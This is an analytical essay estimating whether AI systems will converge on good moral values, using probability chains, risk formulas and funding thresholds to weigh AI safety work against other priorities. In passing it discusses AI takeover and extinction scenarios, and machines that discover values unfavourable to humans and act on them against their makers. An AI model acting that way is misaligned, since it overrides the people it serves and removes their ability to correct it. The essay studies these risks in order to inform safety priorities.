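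A blogger who made a similar argument in 2023 was 85 percent confident in moral realism and expected the most dangerous AI systems to be very good at reasoning in general. The blogger argued that such a system would have to understand mathematics and logic to take over the world, so it should be able to work out moral facts too. It would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and it would change its goals, much as people use reflection to overcome instincts that evolution gave them. After considering objections, the blogger ended up with a credence of about 50 percent in the orthogonality thesis.

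If moral truth is the only reason to doubt orthogonality, these numbers imply that the rest of the argument has about a 59 percent chance of working if realism is true, since 0.5 / 0.85 ≈ 0.59.

The blogger also offers a realist's wager. On this argument, we can ignore the possibility that moral realism is false when we decide what to do, because nothing would then matter and it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. The blogger gives this reasoning a 50 percent chance of being right. Given a 15 percent chance that realism is false, there is a 7.5 percent chance that realism is false and the wager fails (0.15 × 0.5). From this, the blogger infers a 92.5 percent chance that realism is true.

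The inference is a mistake, because a reason to ignore a possibility doesn't make it less likely. A more charitable version sets aside the 7.5 percent of cases in which nothing matters, so that realism is true in 0.85 / 0.925, or about 92 percent, of the rest. That figure might be relevant to someone deciding what to care about, but it doesn't help predict what a machine will do. If there are no moral truths, the machine can't discover any, even if it was sensible for us to bet that it would. Antirealists can also reject the wager's premise, because someone who thinks morality depends on what people care about can still care a great deal about whether everyone dies.

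The argument largely leaves out timing, one of the four conditions. The blogger imagines a system 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann, and deals with earlier systems only by suggesting that the dangerous ones will quickly become very generally intelligent. The blogger says that if killing us is objectively good, we should be killed, which replaces the human standard of friendliness with a different one. The blogger also tries to explain why intelligent psychopaths are not a counterexample, but doesn't estimate how many machines would be exceptions. It is unclear how widely the argument applies, because it is about fully rational agents.

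Suppose we generously treat the blogger's 50 percent as the chance that realism, knowledge and motivation all hold for nearly all systems. The illustration put that chance at about 21 percent. Keeping its figures for timing and friendliness, the total becomes

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

The total would be 20 percent by the blogger's own standard, which doesn't require the result to be good for humans. The blogger is still very worried about AI and gives it about an 8 percent chance of ending humanity.

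### Do long chains mislead?

A critic could object that multiplying so many factors is bound to produce a small number. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, for a combined chance of about 1.6 percent. Once Trump had passed four of the six stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but the odds on prediction markets were 74 percent.

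Yudkowsky thinks the main mistake was failing to adjust the later probabilities for the earlier successes. A candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Similarly, if machines turned out to know the moral truth and care about it deeply, we would probably be wrong about other things too, and might need to be more optimistic about timing.

Caution can also make the combined probability too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read about overconfidence may be reluctant to give any step a high probability, which can drive the apparent probability of anything toward zero. If five steps each have a 95 percent chance, the combined probability is 77 percent. A forecaster who cautiously gives each step 80 percent will get 33 percent.

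These are good reasons to choose the factors carefully, but every factor is still needed. Machines that learned the moral truth too late would not protect us, however likely the other steps were. Someone who thinks 4 percent is too low should therefore say which factors are wrong. Suppose we allow for how the steps support one another by raising knowledge to 90 percent, motivation and timing to 60 percent each, and friendliness to 70 percent. With realism still at 65 percent, the combined probability is about 15 percent. This is more than three times as high, but still far too low to defeat the catastrophe argument.

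People who don't multiply the probabilities may make the opposite mistake. In a 1974 passage that Farnam Street quotes, Daniel Kahneman describes studies in which people overestimated the chance that several events would all happen. They seemed to start from the probability of a single event and not adjust it enough. Someone who hears five plausible steps toward benevolent machines may similarly think the conclusion is about as plausible as each step.

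Defenders of convergence may object that multiplying the probabilities of many conditions makes benevolent machines look less likely than they are. But some estimates of AI risk also multiply several steps, so by the same reasoning they may understate the chance of catastrophe.

### Several routes at once

A single chain of conditions can also be too pessimistic because it leaves out routes that don't depend on moral truth, such as learning, cooperation and ordinary commercial training.

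Suppose, again only for illustration, that the chance of satisfying all four conditions is 4 percent for moral truth, 10 percent for learning, 5 percent for cooperation and 20 percent for ordinary training. If no two of these could succeed together, we could add them and get 39 percent. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − (0.96 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

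If the three less likely routes succeeded only in cases where ordinary training also did, the total would be 20 percent. The four estimates are therefore compatible with any total from 20 to 39 percent, depending on how much the routes overlap.

The conditions probably overlap a good deal, because the same problems could keep several of them from holding. If systems become dangerous very early, there may be too little time for any kind of convergence. A malicious developer could also defeat both learning and ordinary training.

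This limits how much we gain by thinking of more routes. Ten independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would give a total of 65 percent. But suppose there is a 40 percent chance that danger comes late enough for convergence to be possible, and that each route then has a 25 percent chance of working, independently of the others. Each still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the total for all ten is

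0.4 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.38

However many routes we add, the total can never exceed 40 percent, because they all fail when danger comes early.

According to Kahneman, people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, so critics of convergence may give too little weight to the alternatives. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a long list of alternatives can also make the total probability seem too high. If someone lists 20 independent routes and gives each a 5 percent chance when the right figure is 1 percent, the chance that at least one occurs comes out at 64 percent instead of 18.

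Routes can also interfere with one another. Ordinary training might give machines goals that suit humans, but the machines might then discover a moral truth that doesn't suit us and act on it. Stronger moral motivation would make the moral-truth route more likely to succeed, but would also make the benefits of ordinary training easier to lose. A machine less motivated by moral truth may therefore be safer, unless that truth is very likely to be good for humans.

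## How much credence would change priorities

Most people who take convergence seriously are unsure whether it will protect us, but they still have to decide what to do. As Häggström argues about the Moral Realism Tall Order, a credence strictly between zero and one lowers the risk without removing it.

### The risk that remains

Let p be someone's credence that convergence will meet all four conditions, which they might reach by multiplying the conditions together. Let r₁ be the risk of an AI catastrophe if it does, and r₀ the risk if it doesn't. The overall risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

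R = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀

Suppose r₀ is 10 percent, which is close to Häggström's estimate of the risk over the next hundred years. Some people think the risk is higher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

If r₁ is zero, a 50 percent credence in convergence leaves a risk of 5 percent, 90 percent leaves 1 percent, and 99 percent leaves 0.1 percent. The illustrative 4 percent for the moral-truth route would barely reduce the risk, from 10 percent to 9.6 percent.

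But r₁ is probably not zero, because people could still have bad goals even if machines had good ones. Cappelen and colleagues mention an already very powerful terrorist group that needs only a little help from an AI system to threaten humanity. That system might be too weak for its own goals to matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power as challenges separate from AI takeover. If these dangers add up to a 2 percent risk, even full confidence in convergence can't bring the total risk below 2 percent.

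| Credence in convergence | Risk if r₁ = 0 | Risk if r₁ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 6% |
| 90% | 1% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, someone with 99 percent credence should attribute about 95 percent of the remaining risk to people and 5 percent to machines with bad goals.

Someone using this formula can easily count the chance of convergence twice. A published estimate of AI risk usually already allows for some chance that machines turn out well, whereas r₀ assumes that convergence has failed. If someone's overall estimate is 10 percent, their credence in convergence is 20 percent and r₁ is zero, then r₀ must be 12.5 percent. Reducing the 10 percent by another fifth would be a mistake, because it already accounts for convergence.

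Even a large drop in someone's estimate of AI risk can leave a large risk. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If r₀ were 45 percent and r₁ zero, a drop that big would require a credence of about 86 percent in convergence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out that a one in 20 chance of extinction could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

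### When to work on something else

The size of a risk doesn't settle whether to work on it, because the work might achieve little and other problems matter too. Suppose that if convergence fails, a year of work on AI safety does k times as much good as a year on the best alternative, and that if convergence holds, the safety work does no good at all. The alternative does the same amount of good in both cases, which we can call 1. Safety work is then the better choice while

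(1 − p) × k > 1, or p < 1 − 1/k

If k is 1.2, safety work stops being the top priority once credence in convergence reaches 17 percent. The threshold is 50 percent if k is 2, and 90 percent if k is 10. Two people who both give convergence a 30 percent chance can therefore disagree about priorities without either making a mistake, because they may assume different values of k.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value, even for people who care mainly about the very long run. This is a reason to think k could be close to 1. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10 percent of the value it could have achieved. The expected value is therefore 8 percent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, while making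 the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 80 percent. The example compares the size of the two problems, not how much a year of work would do about either, so it doesn't establish a value for k. But it does show that k need not be enormous just because extinction would be terrible.

The threshold rises if safety work is still useful when convergence holds. Tools for monitoring AI systems, for example, might also catch people who misuse them. If such work is worth v in that case, it stays ahead while

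p < (k − 1) / (k − v)

With k at 2 and v at 0.5, the threshold is 67 percent instead of 50.

At least one researcher has changed his priorities for reasons like these. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. Writing as agarriga in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he lists the problems he would now put first, including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the danger that one person gains permanent power over everyone else. AI systems with good goals would not automatically solve any of these problems.

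He thinks people should still do all the obvious things for alignment and watch for signs of trouble. His confidence counts mainly against speculative research, where one would expect k to be lowest.

### A gradual shift

The most valuable work on a problem usually gets done first, and each additional researcher adds less, so not everyone should switch at once when p passes the threshold.

To allow for this, suppose a funder spends a share s of its budget on safety and the rest on the best alternative, and that the value of each rises with the logarithm of what it receives:

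V = (1 − p) × k × ln s + ln(1 − s)

Here k compares the two when they receive equal amounts. The best share for safety is

s = (1 − p)k / (1 + (1 − p)k)

If k is 2, a funder who gives convergence no chance should spend 67 percent of its budget on safety. At a credence of 20 percent the share falls to 62 percent, at 50 percent it is 50 percent, and at 90 percent it is 17 percent. So even a credence of 20 percent, well below the simple threshold of 50 percent, should move about a twentieth of the budget away from safety. The logarithm probably exaggerates the value of the first small amount spent, but any model with diminishing returns will tend to make the share change gradually as credence rises.

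The case for safety work can also get stronger while credence in convergence rises. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose the chance that convergence fails falls from 20 to 10 percent, while k rises from 4 to 12 because a failure would now do more damage. The expected value of safety work then rises from 0.8 to 1.2 times that of the alternative. Someone who was right to work on something else should now switch to safety, despite being more optimistic about machines' goals.

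### A choice nobody can take back

A funder that misjudges convergence can move its money back next year. But suppose a developer is about to release a very powerful system and is considering a safeguard, such as several more months of testing. It would cost 0.1 percent of everything at stake, and would remove a 10 percent risk of losing all of it if convergence fails. Omitting the safeguard makes sense only if

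(1 − p) × 10% < 0.1%

which requires a credence above 99 percent.

If a safeguard sacrifices a share c of what is at stake and removes a risk of r, rejecting it requires a credence in convergence of 1 − c/r. With r at 10 percent, the required credence would be 90 percent if c were 1 percent, and 50 percent if c were 5 percent. This is the earlier threshold with k equal to r/c, and k is high here because c is so small relative to r. Someone who is 95 percent confident in convergence could therefore leave AI safety for another career and still insist on the safeguard.

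The safeguard looks even better if the developer might learn during the delay whether its system is harmful, because it can still release a harmless system later but may be unable to undo the release of a harmful one.

This way of deciding avoids a problem Vredenburgh raises for the precautionary principle, which can permit each of many risky steps yet forbid the whole series. Suppose the 10 percent risk comes from 100 releases, each adding roughly 0.1 percent, and a safeguard for each release costs 0.001 percent. The ratio of cost to risk is still about 1 to 100, so the required credence is still 99 percent whether we consider one release or all of them.

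That holds only if the developer counts everyone's losses. Cappelen and colleagues note that companies and governments racing to build AI don't bear the full risk they create. If a developer pays the whole cost of the safeguard but cares about only a twentieth of the possible harm, it treats the 10 percent risk as 0.5 percent, and a credence of 80 percent would be enough for it to skip the safeguard. So we should be wary when a developer says it is confident enough in its system's values to do without one.

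### Different failures, different responses

A single number for p hides the reason convergence might fail, which can matter more for deciding what to do than the number itself.

If the danger is that convergence comes too late, people need to protect themselves in the meantime, for example by keeping dangerous systems away from weapons and critical infrastructure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers which challenges people can leave for an aligned superintelligence to solve, and identifies some that arise too early for this. Surviving until machines have good values is plainly a challenge that arises too early.

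If a system's goal could converge on any of several end points, some good and some bad, people should steer it toward a good one. Häggström says the main task of alignment research would then be to start the goal in the right basin of attraction. Designers would not have to specify the final goal exactly, because every starting goal in that basin would lead to the same end point.

According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Dalrymple thinks some AI systems are already "in basin" enough that their further reflection will more likely than not be good for humanity. But "more likely than not" allows for a nearly 50% chance of failure, so it would be well worth finding out which basin a system is in before letting it reflect very far.

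If AI systems reliably converged on values that are bad for humans, we could do little to steer them. If Mulgan is right that machines built to be friendly could end up dismissing us for some higher purpose, designing them with more care might make things worse. The best response would be not to build systems capable of converging. Cappelen and colleagues explain why this would be hard: people disagree about the danger, the benefits of AI are tempting, and anyone who stops may fall behind. They think a ban would be more likely after a serious accident, but machines that behave well until they converge might not cause one before then.

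Occasional exceptions to convergence call for ways to detect and disable the few bad systems, perhaps with help from the good ones. If only some designs converge, developers should use those designs and governments should restrict the others.

Training machines to reflect more deeply on ethics would help if they were heading toward good values too slowly, but it would do harm if they were heading toward values that have no place for humans, because they would get there sooner. Two people with the same credence in convergence could therefore disagree about whether anyone should do this research if they expected different failures.

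### When convergence depends on effort

So far we have treated p as fixed, as if people could estimate the chance of convergence but not change it. But some of the most plausible routes to convergence depend on what developers do. Garriga-Alonso, for example, thinks machines become good through human writing, further training and the help that each aligned model can give in supervising the next, rather than through intelligence alone.

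Suppose the chance of convergence is 90 percent if developers continue safety work and 60 percent if they stop. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent without convergence (r₀) and zero with it (r₁), the overall risk is 1 percent if they continue and 4 percent if they stop. Someone who looked only at the 90 percent might conclude that the work is unnecessary, even though it removes three quarters of the risk. In such a case, safety work can be valuable even if convergence holds, because the work may be the reason it does.

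Cappelen and colleagues suggest that decisions should perhaps depend on the probability of doom given each safety strategy, rather than on a single overall probability. The overall figure already includes a guess about which strategy people will choose.

Several researchers who see progress on alignment also stress that much depends on further effort. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer that alignment being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved, and that current models are still an easy case because they aren't really superhuman.

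Confidence in convergence justifies stopping this work only to the extent that convergence would happen anyway.

### Planning for the cases where effort matters

Someone might argue that p should not affect priorities. If convergence holds, we will be fine whatever we do, so we should plan as if it fails.

This would be right if reducing the risk from bad machine goals were the only useful thing to do. But people who would otherwise work on safety could cure diseases or prevent bioterrorism, and these still matter if machines turn out well. Let a be the value of the best alternative when convergence holds, compared with its value of 1 when convergence fails. Safety work is then ahead while

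p < (k − 1) / (k − 1 + a)

Suppose the alternative to safety work is worth 1 if convergence fails and a if it holds, while safety work is worth k if convergence fails and nothing if it holds. The argument assumes that a is zero, which makes safety work always the better choice. If k is 2, the alternative becomes the better choice once credence in convergence passes 50 percent when a is 1, or 25 percent when a is 3. The alternative could well be worth more if convergence holds, because more people would live to benefit from it.

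MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people should give extra weight to scenarios in which their actions matter more, but they think actions matter more when there is a lot of convergence. They contrast a world in which beings with different preferences almost never come to agree about what is good with one in which a fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs would agree under good conditions and act on that agreement.

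In the world without agreement, the obvious way to promote your values is to gain power. Suppose you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to be a hundred-millionth as valuable as it would be if you had all of it. If you spend your life increasing your power a hundredfold, you increase the future's value by about a millionth of what it would be under your complete control.

Suppose again that, in the world with broad agreement, humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival and would then achieve 10 percent of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 gains as much as the hundredfold increase in power, since 0.00001 × 0.1 is one millionth of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a lifetime of work could do better than that, so they would act much more on the assumption that broad agreement is possible.

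Their argument usefully shows that people who believe in convergence still have reason to worry about catastrophe. In their example, humanity has a one in five chance of not surviving even in the world with broad agreement. Convergence that depends on good circumstances, such as time to reflect, doesn't meet the timing condition. It also makes protecting the future more important, because it makes the future worth more.

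The argument is weaker by a species-neutral standard if the AIs that replaced us would also converge on what is good, because much of the future's value might then survive our extinction.

### Small chances of enormous losses

If the stakes are high enough, even a minuscule doubt about convergence can seem to outweigh everything else. Anyone who reasoned like this would never change priorities, no matter how strong the evidence for convergence became. Critics often compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God however unlikely his existence is, because the possible reward is infinite.

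Häggström explicitly rejects the comparison because a risk of around 10 percent is not minuscule. Being confident in convergence does not necessarily make the risk minuscule either. If r₀ is 10 percent and r₁ is zero, a 99 percent credence in convergence still leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is an expected loss of 8 million lives in a world of 8 billion people, not counting anyone not yet born. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a million could ignore this risk only if their credence in convergence were above 99.999 percent.

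At a credence of 99.9999 percent, the expected loss would be 800 lives. Preventing that would still be worth some effort, but many other problems would be more urgent. Keeping AI at the top of the list would require an appeal to vast numbers of future people, and the comparison with Pascal would then be fair.

One person's effect on the risk may be very small even when the risk is large. If 1,000 people together could reduce it by one percentage point, each would reduce it by an average of one in 100,000. That is still equivalent to each person saving 80,000 lives, and the group as a whole makes a substantial difference. It would be odd to say that each member is chasing a fantasy when the group has an ordinary chance of success.

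Tiny probabilities can also support opposite conclusions. If a one-in-a-billion chance that safety work prevents extinction is a reason to do it, then a one-in-a-billion chance that it causes extinction is an equally good reason not to. We would need evidence about which is more likely, but we rarely have any at such small probabilities.

### Other reasons we might survive

Even if convergence fails, something else may save us, and r₀ has to reflect this. Cappelen and colleagues treat their four survival stories as layers of protection: scientific barriers, a ban, harmless goals and effective oversight. Each layer has some chance of working if the ones before it have failed. If that chance is 50 percent for every layer, the probability that humanity is destroyed is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent.

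Convergence belongs to the layer about goals. If it raises that layer's chance of working from 50 to 90 percent, the probability of destruction falls from 6.25 to 1.25 percent for someone who gives each of the other three layers a 50 percent chance. For someone who gives each of them a 90 percent chance, it falls from 0.05 to 0.01 percent. The risk falls by four fifths in both cases, but by five percentage points in the first and only 0.04 in the second. Convergence therefore matters most to people who expect the other protections to fail.

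The layer about goals also requires less than convergence does. Cappelen and colleagues point out that we could survive if machines were interested only in obscure mathematics, or left Earth to explore space. These machines might have very different final goals, so humanity could survive without any convergence. Cappelen and colleagues don't think we should count on this, partly because if machines left, developers would build others that stayed and worked.

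We can also calculate how likely harmless goals have to be. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a scientific barrier or a ban stops dangerous AI, and a 40 percent chance that oversight works if machines do have bad goals. To keep the probability of destruction at or below 5 percent, the chance x of harmless goals has to satisfy

0.2 × (1 − x) × 0.6 ≤ 0.05

so x must be at least 58 percent. Without any hope of oversight, it would have to be 75 percent.

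But the layers can interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. On this view, some safety work makes a ban less likely, which would lower k. They recommend preparing to turn any accidents that do happen into support for a ban, but not causing accidents or letting every accident happen. Vredenburgh warns that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would arguably be treating the victims merely as a means.

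Confidence in convergence could also weaken the other layers. Suppose each layer really has a 50 percent chance of working, but people become convinced that machines will have good goals. They see less need for a ban and spend less on oversight, so each of these now has only a 30 percent chance of working. The probability of destruction is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 12 percent, nearly twice what it was before.
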